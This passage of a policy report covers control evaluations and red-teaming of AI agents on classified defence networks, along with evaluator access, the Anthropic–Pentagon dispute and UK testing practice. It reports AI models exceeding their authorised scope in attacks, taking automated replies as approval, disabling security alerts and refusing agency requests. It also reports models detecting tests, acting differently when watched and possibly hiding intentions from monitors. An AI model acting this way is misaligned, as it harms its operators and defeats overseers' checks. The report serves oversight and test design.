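METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has done some of the most relevant work outside government. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of misalignment in AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to the report, the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR could use that experience in a control evaluation, but a military network is very different from an AI company's internal systems.

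Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced a Washington office and plans to hire national security specialists. It is unclear whether Apollo's or METR's staff hold clearances. Apollo began in London, so foreign ownership and staff citizenship could make a facility clearance harder to get. Because Apollo offers a monitoring tool called Watcher, it should not score a test of safeguards that include Watcher.

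Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, also argues that outside testers need to see more of a model's internals. Most have "black-box" access, which means they can send the model inputs and read its outputs. The paper argues that this is inadequate now that models can recognize when they are being tested. In one experiment, researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed its thoughts about being in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 percent to 24.2 percent. When they inserted such thoughts in a related experiment, the rate fell from 24.5 percent to 18.6 percent. A tester with black-box access could not have made those edits.

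Reading the model's reasoning doesn't solve the whole problem either. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos Preview, it found unspoken awareness of being evaluated at a rate of 6.5 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for awareness the model put into words. Apollo Research wants outside testers to have the raw reasoning, the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer), versions of the model with fewer restrictions, and the ability to train the model further. More generally, Apollo thinks outside testers should get whatever access a company's own testers had, unless the company can show that outsiders don't need it.

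This is a strong argument for scheming evaluations, but it applies less directly to control evaluations, where the red team takes the model's place. Access to the model's internals would still help the office choose a strong enough red team, since it could reveal that the model had underperformed on purpose in a capability evaluation. Testers would also need to see the model's reasoning if the safeguards relied on reading it. Otherwise, the office could start with access to the assistant's tools and permissions and leave access to its activations for later, which should make negotiations with the supplier easier.

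Suppliers do have legitimate reasons to be careful about outside access. Each person with deep access could leak information, and a company can't take back stolen weights. Supporting outside testers also takes up the time of the company's own specialists. Before their current arrangements, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, according to a Reuters report relayed in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Reviewers may need some of those secrets to judge a model's risks.

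Apollo suggests one compromise, doing the sensitive work in isolated environments. For a classified test, the agency could provide a secure room where the developer's cleared engineers operate the model and the testers inspect the results. It could also divide the work so that no outsider sees both the model's internals and the network's details. This would lower the risk of a damaging leak, though the testers would depend on the developer's engineers to run the model honestly.

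### Do the embedded evaluators reach classified deployments?

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access much like an employee's. Both also signed a White House accord that month, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. There is no public sign that either commitment extends to classified deployments.

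Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started work under the new arrangement. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture, according to NDTV. The ban on customer data would rule out most of a control evaluation, because an agency's reports, mailboxes and activity logs are all customer data. In any case, Freedom Bunker quotes Michael as saying in November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war or supply chain activities, although he did not rule out other uses.

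OpenAI supplies the Pentagon's classified networks, but its programme of outside assessments covers other things. On November 16 it announced agreements with four organisations (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months studying models during training, evaluation and internal deployment, meaning OpenAI's own use of its models (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which uses rewards to train a model, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment evaluations (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

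The access is also narrower than critics expected. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen these relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised.

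The accord doesn't appear to solve this problem. OpenAI says it has committed to independent assessments of its safety controls, and those controls could conceivably include the classifiers it runs for the Pentagon. But a company can't give its auditor a security clearance or access to a government network. At most, the auditor could check the company's side of the arrangement, such as how it trained the model and who can change the classifiers.

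Even that limited check would be useful. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version misses problems that arise earlier in development. An evaluator who had seen a model try to evade monitoring during training could warn a cleared red team, which could then try the same tactic on the copy of the Secret network. The companies would have to let the evaluator share this information, but the red team would not need to share anything in return.

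### What the Anthropic dispute means for testing

Anthropic barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon demanded to use it for all lawful purposes. After talks failed, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on March 3, 2026, under two laws.

The government's main argument was that Claude might refuse to work at a dangerous moment. It told the court that the model had refused to answer questions from an agency's researchers, and that the company had objected that a possible operation would breach its terms (Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026)). A refusal during active operations could lead to deaths. According to Freedom Bunker, Michael also complained in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. That complaint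 was broader than the original dispute, which centred on two uses.

Anthropic argued that the Pentagon was punishing it for its public views on AI safety, that the law was meant for suppliers who act maliciously, and that the company had no fair chance to respond before the decision. Anthropic had since fixed the refusals the court cited, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

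The courts have split on the two designations. In August, a federal court in California struck down one as unconstitutional retaliation. On September 25, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1, holding that the law behind it does not require malice. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that such requests usually fail but thinks this one has better prospects. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request. There was no sign of a decision by early December, so the second designation stands.

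The most important part of the ruling for testing concerns who can change the model. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the government version of its model, after deployment. The majority still found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. But a supplier needs to be able to send updates if a red team finds a weakness in its part of the safeguards. OpenAI presents its power to update classifiers as a protection. After this ruling, a future administration might treat that power as a reason to exclude the company, although the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms and has not threatened to do so.

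Suppliers may also become less willing to report bad results. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that no company could keep its safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). CNAS also warns that if buyers penalise a model because its written reasoning reveals bad intentions, developers may train it to hide them.

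A designation can also affect the test itself. The supplier's cleared engineers are likely to leave with the model, even though the office may need them to explain an earlier result. Defence contractors may have to report where they use Anthropic's products on government work and stop using them if the Pentagon tells them to. That could include using Claude to produce red-team attempts. If the replacement tool were less capable, the red team might no longer be as capable as the model it is simulating.

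Part of the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was about refusals, which testers can measure. The two could have agreed on 400 legitimate tasks from the agency's work, a limit on refusals, and an outside scorer. Ten refusals would be a rate of 2.5 percent, and the scorer could record which ones would have delayed an operation. The result would not have decided whether a company may forbid autonomous weapons, but it would have given the court better evidence than a few disputed incidents.

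### Clearing, mixing and paying the testers

Agencies could clear specialists before a particular model needs testing. If twenty people from independent evaluators held clearances, an FFRDC could bring them in as consultants, so each small nonprofit would not need a facility clearance. An agency would still have to sponsor them and find them enough classified work to justify the clearances. The specialists would also have to accept limits on what they publish, which may put off people whose organisations value open reporting.

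An FFRDC could run the test of the invented assistant, with two or three cleared specialists in AI scheming designing the attempts. Analysts from the office would identify the reports and routing scripts that matter most. The developer's engineers would explain the assistant's tools and help the blue team, but they wouldn't know when the attempts would come. The Pentagon's operational test office could again score the exercise.

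The other difficulty is that independent evaluation has no settled funding system, as Anthropic concedes. The company is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding. Self-funding protects the nonprofits' independence, but few could afford to retest a classified system every time a supplier changed the model.

The agency could instead pay from a testing budget that neither the supplier nor the office buying the assistant controls. At an assumed $300 an hour, the 600 hours of red-team work in the earlier example would cost $180,000. Twelve same-sized retests a year would cost about $2.2 million, not counting scorers, reviewers and the test network. If the government wanted suppliers to contribute, it could have them pay into a shared fund without giving them a say in who did the testing. This separation would matter even more if agencies followed Pistillo and Stix and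 wrote failure rates into prototype agreements, because the supplier's next contract would then depend on the score.

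## What could the UK AI Security Institute and other allied bodies do?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) seems to have more of the skills needed for control evaluations than any US government body. According to AISI, its Control Red Team was testing the monitors that frontier AI companies use internally by July 2026. But AISI is a civilian organisation, and its published work is about commercial models. To test AI on a military network, it would need a defence ministry to clear its staff, give them access and act on their findings.

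### AISI's remit and connections

The British government set up AISI in 2023 to study the capabilities and risks of the most advanced models, often before they are launched. AISI is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government said from the start that AISI would not be a regulator, and AISI's work with Anthropic and OpenAI is voluntary. It also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind and, since May 2026, a partnership with Microsoft. Like CAISI, it would need an agency to give it access to the network where a model is in use.

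AISI is much better funded than CAISI, and its technical team had already passed 30 researchers by May 2024.

AISI's links to British intelligence are fairly close. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advised on its harder cyber tests, and Adam Beaumont, AISI's director in 2025, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. Its links to defence are harder to judge. In February 2025 the government said AISI would work on the risks of frontier AI with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research arm, but the institute's public list of its work up to October 2026 mentions the NCSC and not the ministry.

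### The test of GPT-6 Astra

The best public example of AISI's skill is its pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, described in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). AISI asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity exercise. Other language models simulated everything the model could interact with, so no real system was at risk. AISI ran the test with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off to measure what the model would attempt "with no interventions".

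Astra completed a harmful attack outside its assigned scope in 29.2 percent of runs. The rate was 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally attacked targets outside those parts, so vague instructions can't fully explain the attacks.

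Unlike the two older models, Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Many offices will rely on an assistant to ask before it does anything risky. They should check who answers those requests outside working hours, and what the assistant does if nobody gives it a clear yes or no.

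AISI considers the main limitation of the result to be that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. This could have moved the rate in either direction, since a model might be more careful in a test, or less careful because nothing in it is real. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports a more favourable result from the company's own evaluations, in which Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both findings could be right. AISI seems to have modelled its scenarios on recent incidents, so it tested situations where trouble was most likely, and a model can improve on average while getting worse in a few situations.

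The 29.2 percent figure measures propensity, meaning how often a model does something when it is free to do it. It is not a control evaluation result, because AISI had deliberately removed a safeguard and had no blue team trying to stop the model.

The two measures can even point in opposite directions. Suppose an agency could have Astra behind safeguards that stop 99 percent of such attacks, or Sol behind safeguards that stop 90 percent. At AISI's rates, Astra would do harm in about 0.3 percent of similar runs and Sol in about 0.6 percent. The agency would be safer with the model that misbehaves more. (Real work would seldom resemble AISI's scenarios, so neither figure predicts what would happen in an office.)

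A propensity test can still help a red team decide what to try. AISI found past incidents useful for this, but warned that finding new kinds of failure "remains an urgent and open technical question". A red team that only copied what Astra had done would miss any new kinds of failure in the next model.

AISI's more recent work also raises the standard for the red team. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI spent five months building a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and a median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. That would buy 34 minutes of a red-teamer's time at the $300 an hour assumed earlier. An all-human red team would probably be weaker than this model at attacking networks, and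 would need to use the model or one as capable.

This was a capability evaluation, again with the model's cyber safeguards off, and it had no human defenders. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team. A control evaluation would include such a team.

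### How the Ministry of Defence tests AI

Britain's main rules for military AI are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. They are departmental policy rather than law, and they give AISI no role.

Most of the evidence comes from the project team and its supplier. A separate verification team then checks a machine-learning model against data held out from training. The tests must include realistic edge cases and show that the system behaves safely outside the conditions it was designed for. After an update, the team has to test old behaviour as well as new. If it tested the system outside its final setting, it must analyse and address the differences. These requirements would suit a control evaluation, but the ministry doesn't ask for one. The policy does not mention scheming, misalignment or red teams, and it treats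 the adversary as an outsider who corrupts the data or feeds the system misleading inputs.

Who signs off depends on how the ministry rates a system's ethical risk, a broad category that includes physical harm and unreliable behaviour:

| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The defence organisation concerned, such as one of the armed services |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the investment approvals committee |
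| Severe or critical | The second permanent secretary, a top civil servant, or exceptionally a minister |

According to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*, each major defence organisation also has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its board must send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement of assurance backed by evidence that others can audit.

The weak point is that officials rate the risk that would remain with the safeguards in place and "working as intended". Suppose the invented assistant from earlier sections would be a severe risk with no safeguards, but only a moderate one with its reviewers and off switch. The organisation that wants the assistant could then approve it without needing more senior review, even if no one had ever tested whether the reviewers catch anything. The ministry could fix this with a rule that a safeguard lowers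 the rating only after it has passed a test against a hostile system.

British policy is stronger than section 1533 of the US defence act on what happens after a bad result. If a system presents an unacceptable risk, the ministry must halt its development or deployment until it can manage that risk. It must also take a system out of use, pending review, if the system behaves outside acceptable bounds. A failed control evaluation could reasonably trigger the first rule, although somebody would have to decide that the failure was serious enough.

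The policy also exempts common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot when the material they produce poses little risk. An assistant that can send Secret reports and change code should not qualify, even if it also drafts summaries as these tools do.

It is unclear how much of this happens in practice. The ministry called the policy an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the tools it needed did not yet exist. Part 2, which contains the toolkit for rating risks, was not public in July 2025, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page from a research project with Dstl. The Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook, described in Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, with templates for recording the risks of each model and of the system around it. The result of a control evaluation would naturally go in the system record. The ministry promised to review the policy at least every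 two years, which made a review due around November 2026.

### Other allies, NATO and China

Australia, Canada, France, Japan and the UK endorsed a US-led declaration on military AI in 2023. It commits them to test such systems rigorously and to be able to deactivate any that show unintended behaviour. A control evaluation would be a good way to check the commitment on deactivation. But the declaration is not binding, and each government can choose its own tests and testers.

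France may have the most promising arrangement. Its AI evaluation institute, INESIA, founded in 2025, brings together existing public research and cybersecurity bodies under the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which answers to the prime minister. The armed forces ministry also has an AI agency, AMIAD, founded in 2024, which could give INESIA's evaluators a system to test. It is unclear whether the two have ever run an adversarial test together.

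Japan's defence ministry issued guidelines in June 2025 for developing equipment that uses AI. Under them, the ministry sorts projects by risk and puts the riskier ones through legal and technical review. This process suits a drone better than a commercial assistant connected to a classified network. In 2021, defence scientists in Australia published a method for assessing the ethical risks of military AI.

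The civilian institutes of Australia and Canada have partnerships with AISI. In 2025, an international network of such institutes ran a joint exercise on testing AI agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information among other threats. An office with a secret network would worry about leaks, so the exercise could give a defence team a starting point, even if its data did not resemble military data.

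NATO's review board for data and AI was developing a certification standard for responsible AI when Britain wrote its policy in 2024. With a shared standard, every member could know what evidence to expect from a supplier. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) collects examples of frameworks and toolkits. Neither the standard nor the collection would supply a red team. NATO has reason to want one because it bought its own version of Maven in 2025, and test results from the Pentagon's version would not automatically apply to it.

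China did not endorse the 2023 declaration. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, it called for human control of weapons systems and for safer, more controllable technology. These principles don't show how the Chinese military tests AI systems or whether anyone there plays the part of a hostile AI.

### Should defence borrow testers or train its own?

A defence ministry could borrow specialists from a civilian institute or build its own team. For Britain, the two options compare roughly as follows.

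| Requirement | AISI lends specialists | Defence builds a team |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance | Some may need it first | Routine |
| Access to the deployed model | Only if the ministry grants it | Good on its own networks |
| Red-team skill | Strong | Probably weak at first |
| Mission knowledge | Weak without military advisers | Strong |
| Independence | Fairly good | Depends on whom the team reports to |
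| Authority to delay deployment | None | Possible, if approval has to wait for its result |

For a first test, borrowing expertise from AISI looks clearly better than developing it in-house. A ministry can give a specialist security clearance or lend an analyst in far less time than it takes to build experience with frontier models. British policy requires the ministry to bring in outside help where its own staff lack the competence, partly to train them. AISI's specialists would have to accept military rules on containment. The ministry would have good reason to insist on this, because agents in AISI's own July 2026 runs used live internet access to act against real people and organisations.

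Borrowing specialists works less well as a permanent arrangement. At the pace assumed earlier, four specialists would need about twelve weeks to make 300 attempts at each of three forbidden outcomes. If the assistant's model changed every three months and each change required a full retest, they would do almost nothing else all year. AISI could not lend people on that scale to every office with an agent.

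A permanent defence team's skills could go out of date quickly, because behind a classified network it might see only two or three models a year. AISI sees many more, often before anyone else outside the developer. Capabilities can change a lot from one model to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into AISI's simulated company network, but its successors did so in every run they finished.

The ministry could get round this by rotating people. AISI specialists might spend a year at Dstl training a small permanent team, whose members could later work at AISI on unreleased models. The team should report to the second permanent secretary, not to the organisation that wants the system. AISI could keep the job of scoring, as long as the people who score a test did not help design the safeguards being tested.

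On an American network, AISI's part would have to be smaller. Britain and the United States agreed in 2024 to test models together, share access to them and exchange experts, and AISI and CAISI have since run several joint evaluations. But the US withholds some secrets even from close allies. AISI's specialists could develop attempts on an unclassified copy of the network, and cleared Americans could repeat them on a classified copy. This would give the Americans a much better red team to start with, though the British might never learn which attempts had worked.

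## Why is a realistic classified test environment hard to build?

A realistic test needs the real network's reports, software and people, but secrecy rules exist largely to stop anyone from copying or sharing them. An agency can invent the reports, but a capable model may detect that they are fake. The agency can instead test inside the classified network, but most of the specialists from the previous sections can't take part there. No single environment solves both problems, so an agency would probably need more than one.

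### Copying an office

An uncleared red team could test the invented assistant only on an unclassified copy of its Secret network, and the office couldn't put any real reports in that copy. Putting one there, even by accident, would be a security breach, and the office might have to take the machines away to remove the classified data.

So somebody has to write fake reports. A language model could produce thousands in a day, but they have to agree with one another. If a report mentions a meeting on Tuesday, the calendar and emails must show the same day, and the attendees must be in the staff directory. Models detect slips like these. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that more powerful models are better at spotting synthetic data, inconsistent answers from tools, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular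 behaviour. Even simulations built from real, anonymised conversations can look artificial if the simulated tools give answers that don't fit. Newer models may detect an environment that earlier ones didn't, so the office would have to keep improving its copy.

The copy can also be too accurate. Under US rules, a collection of unclassified facts can be classified if the facts together reveal something that none of them reveals alone. If the copy had the right number of analysts on each subject and the real rules for deciding which warnings are urgent, a foreign intelligence service could learn a lot from it, even though every report in it was fiction. Somebody would have to review the copy before uncleared testers saw it, and the simplest way to make it safe would be to change the details that made it realistic.

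Mission software is also hard to reproduce, because the scripts that route reports may depend on other classified systems, which the office would have to replace with stand-ins that return plausible answers. A stand-in reproduces only the behavior its author thought to include. If the real mail system lets people recall a message for ten minutes, or drops large attachments without warning, that could decide whether a leak succeeds, but the stand-in may not reproduce either behavior.

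Users' habits are the hardest thing to copy, and they may matter most because so many safeguards depend on people. Analysts might read the assistant's summaries closely or forward them after a glance. They also give it instructions that no test designer would think of. Infobae describes a case at OpenAI in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent turned off security alerts because it thought the instruction covered them too. A test environment that copied the office's software perfectly but included no such user would not have revealed the problem.

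To make the people in the test more realistic, the office could use its logs to find out how long a reviewer usually spends on a flagged action, how many flags are waiting when shifts change, and how often users approve a request within a few seconds. It could then adjust the test until it produced the same numbers. Before the first deployment, the office has no such logs, so it would have to use figures from a similar deployment.

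### Computing power, approvals and tools

An agency testing on a classified network has to use computing capacity in approved facilities, where the test competes with operational work, whereas a company can rent more capacity within minutes. Outside help is also limited. Fortune (2026) describes a handful of infrastructure companies that make commercial AI secure enough for government use. Nicolas Chaillan, the founder of one of them, Ask Sage, puts the market at about $2 billion.

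A control evaluation can use a lot of this capacity. At the 10,000 actions and 100 flags a day assumed earlier, a test of 300 attempts, with one hidden in each simulated day, would need 3 million actions and about 2,500 hours of reviewers' time. Hiding ten attempts in each day would cut this to 300,000 actions and about 250 hours. But if the software flagged all ten, about one flag in eleven would be an attack, and the reviewers would soon be much more alert than they are in their normal work.

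The office could save computing power by recording a week of the assistant's legitimate work and replaying it, but this wouldn't save the reviewers any time. They may also notice if the same week is replayed too often.

Before the copy can run on a classified network, a senior official has to grant it an authority to operate. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534 ("Digital sandbox environments for artificial intelligence")* (2025) gives the legal definition, under which the official authorises a system and explicitly accepts its risks on the basis of an agreed set of security controls. This process suits a control evaluation poorly, because the red team may find that some of the agreed controls don't work, and the office may deliberately weaken one to check whether the red team can find a known gap. The approval should cover such changes in advance, or the testers will have to go back to the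 official for each one.

Congress has tried to speed up these approvals. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists section 1521, which sets mandatory timelines for officials who authorise cloud-hosted systems. A deadline would help the first test of the assistant, but building on a design that officials had already approved would help more, because the office would then need approval only for its additions.

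Some red-team tools are hostile software, and others resemble it. An official would have to decide whether to allow onto a Secret network a program that searches for weak passwords or one that writes misleading summaries. Many commercial tools also call a model over the internet, which is impossible there. A red team that relied on AI would need its own model inside the network, at least as capable as the assistant being tested. If each update to that model had to pass a security check, the team could end up testing the current assistant with an outdated model.

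Staffing the environment is also difficult. CNAS recommends clearing outside experts in advance and keeping them on standby through existing contracts with AI developers. That would be quick, but it would mostly supply the developers' own staff, who shouldn't score tests of their employer's product. Academics with clearances could eventually run tests at universities. The 2026 defence act calls for a strategy to set up secure facilities and networks at selected universities, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary*.

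The Pentagon has few specialists of its own. The office it chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to a finding by Congress's auditors reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Congress has given the military's cyber red teams some protection. Under section 1507 of the act, the Secretary must give Congress a certification before eliminating certain teams that support operational testing.

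### When the model notices the test

Realism matters most for scheming evaluations because models can recognize when they are being tested. This evaluation awareness rose in 2025 from under 10 percent of some tests to over 80 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The newest figures come from a study of six models that two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published in November 2026. According to Infobae, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were in a test in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test runs, but in only 4.6 to 23.5 percent of comparable cases from real use. The models could therefore tell tests from real use fairly well, although some also mistook a fair amount of real work for a test.

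Recent system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models, mostly point the same way:

- GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, quotes this from OpenAI's card.
- Google's Gemini 4 Argon is much more aware than earlier Gemini models, though the evidence on whether this affects its results is mixed (thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*).
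- Claude Sonnet 5 puts its awareness into words significantly more often than earlier Claude models, according to Anthropic.
- Claude Mythos 5 has significant awareness that is "not always verbalized", in the words of Anthropic's card from June 2026.

The last point is the most troublesome, because testers who only read a model's reasoning will miss some of the awareness. According to hugobowne's third-party summary of the card in *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic also examined the internal workings of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview and found signs that it suspected a test in about 29 percent of transcripts. Apollo cites 6.5 percent for unspoken awareness in the same model, presumably from different tests or a stricter way of counting. Such figures can't be used to rank the models, but they do show that awareness is common enough to spoil a result.

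Suppose the assistant completes 1,000 scheming tests without lying. By the rule of three, the office could claim a lying rate below 0.3 percent. But if the assistant recognised 800 of the tests, and would have behaved well in those whatever its aims, only the other 200 are informative and the bound rises to 1.5 percent. If it recognised all 1,000, the office has learned almost nothing about how it behaves at work. If the assistant recognises tests without saying so, the office may not know which of these cases applies.

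Models' awareness of being tested has already limited at least one evaluation. When Apollo tested Claude Opus 4.6, it found no egregious misalignment, but the model often said it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it couldn't get much evidence either way about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, according to a statement quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*.

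Models can behave worse in tests than in real use, so the office can't treat every test result as a best case. Hsu and Arnesen compared a test of whether models respect warnings with similar cases from the anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

The results seemed to depend on what the model thought the test was for. Attempts succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when the model guessed correctly, but only 22.8 percent when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, probably because it took the warnings for a trick. The researchers caution that six models are a small sample and that the test cases only roughly matched the real ones. Even so, the study is good evidence that the error can go in either direction.

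The choice of scenario can matter as much as a model's awareness that it is being tested. After the Hugging Face incident, described below, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Yet in AISI's scenarios, Astra completed out-of-scope attacks in 29.2 percent of runs. An agency that had seen only OpenAI's result would have trusted Astra too much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now cautions that an absence of failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

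#### The effect on control evaluations

Control evaluations are less exposed to the risk that an AI model behaves differently in a test, because the red team takes the assistant's place. But most would still use AI models somewhere, and each of those models could behave differently.

If a model writes the red team's attempts, it might hold back, or treat the exercise as a game and try things that no real attacker would. If the safeguards include an AI monitor, it might be stricter than usual when it recognises a test, which would make the safeguards look better than they are. The same would happen if the real assistant did the legitimate work between attempts and was more careful than on a normal day. The software might then flag 40 actions instead of 100, giving reviewers time to read each one properly.

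People notice tests too, so the office should give reviewers only a wide window of dates for the exercise and keep attempts rare.

### Where to run the test

The office has three realistic choices. It could build an unclassified replica, set up a classified sandbox (a closed test area at the same secrecy level as the real network), or give the assistant limited trial use on the live network.

| | Unclassified replica | Classified sandbox | Limited live trial |
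|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Low to moderate, with invented reports and stand-in software | Good for reports and software, weaker for users' habits | Highest, but only for the work included in the trial |
| Cost | Lowest per attempt, though the fake reports take effort | Highest, because of approvals, secure computing and cleared staff | Little to build, but it takes time from real work |
| Risk | Low if it has no outside connection, though the copy may reveal how the office works | Moderate if it holds real secrets | Highest, since a failure can harm real work |
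| Who can take part | Almost anyone the office trusts, including uncleared specialists | Cleared people who need to know the material | Cleared testers and the office's own staff |

The replica is the best place to develop red-team attempts. Independent evaluators or AISI could easily try a thousand ideas there and keep the few dozen that really differ. A low success rate in the replica would be weak evidence about the real network, because the replica's mail system and reviewers would be substitutes.

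The sandbox is the right place for the 300 counted attempts. It could hold copies of real reports, but each copy would expose more secrets to a model and a red team that the office has only begun to trust. Old reports with the most sensitive sources removed would be a sensible compromise. Ready-made tests might eventually reduce the cost. The harness that the Defense Innovation Unit requested would include benchmarks for unclassified, secret and top secret work, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*.

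A live trial should then check whether the sandbox was realistic. It can't replace the sandbox, because 30 attempts without a failure only bound the failure rate at about 10 percent, but it can reveal a large difference in how people behave. Suppose reviewers in the sandbox missed 5 percent of the harmful actions that the software flagged. In 30 similar attempts on the live network, the office would expect them to miss one or two. If they missed twelve, the office couldn't rely on the sandbox result, however many runs it came from.

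The attempts in a live trial should use dummy reports that look secret but contain nothing true, so that a leak does no harm. An analyst might still pass a fictional warning to a commander, so the scorer would need a list of every dummy and be able to withdraw one within minutes. The trial should start with low-stakes tasks, as in Apollo's plan, and with a handful of mailboxes whose owners have agreed to take part.

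Collins (2026) reports in *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption* that the Pentagon's CDAO started a 180-day pilot in May 2026, which places technical experts in operational units to build AI into their missions. The pilot is meant to speed up adoption, and Collins doesn't mention a red team. But experts who sit beside users for months could also record the users' habits that a sandbox needs to copy, with very little extra work.

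### Sandboxes under section 1534

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to coordinate its AI sandboxes, but mainly so that staff can learn and experiment. Section 1534 of the 2026 defence act required the CDAO to set up a task force by April 1, 2026 and brief the defence committees on its goals by August 1. There seems to be no public account of whether the CDAO met either deadline. The task force is due to end on January 1, 2030.

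Some of its duties would help testers considerably. It must identify what sandboxes across the department have in common, including their computing needs, and list what already exists. It must also streamline the authority to operate for each part of a common design where possible. An office that wanted to test an assistant could then start from an approved sandbox and add its own reports and scripts.

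But a control evaluation needs a different environment from the one the act describes. The act defines a sandbox as isolated from operational systems, usable without specialised technical knowledge, and meant to suit both beginners and experts. That makes sense for a clerk trying a chatbot for the first time, and Basumallik and colleagues praise Congress for paying attention to such users. A red team needs something closer to the real office, including its clumsy software and overworked reviewers. Section 1534 doesn't require red-teaming or specify the classification levels at which the department should build sandboxes.

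Most of the task force's members are information and AI chiefs from the services and commands. The membership list includes no testing office, although the chair can add one.

Basumallik and colleagues also point out that the act has little detail on how a successful experiment should move from a sandbox into real use. They want the task force to plan how it will judge whether a system is ready. A control evaluation would be a good final step for any agent with wide permissions, and the task force could recommend one without new legislation.

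#### What cyber ranges can teach

CNAS suggests the cyber range as a better model for test environments. A cyber range is a closed network where military and security teams practise attack and defence on copies of real systems. Staff can reset it after each exercise, and many units can share it. CNAS thinks new national security AI institutes, provided for in section 224 of the 2026 act, could help build something similar for AI.

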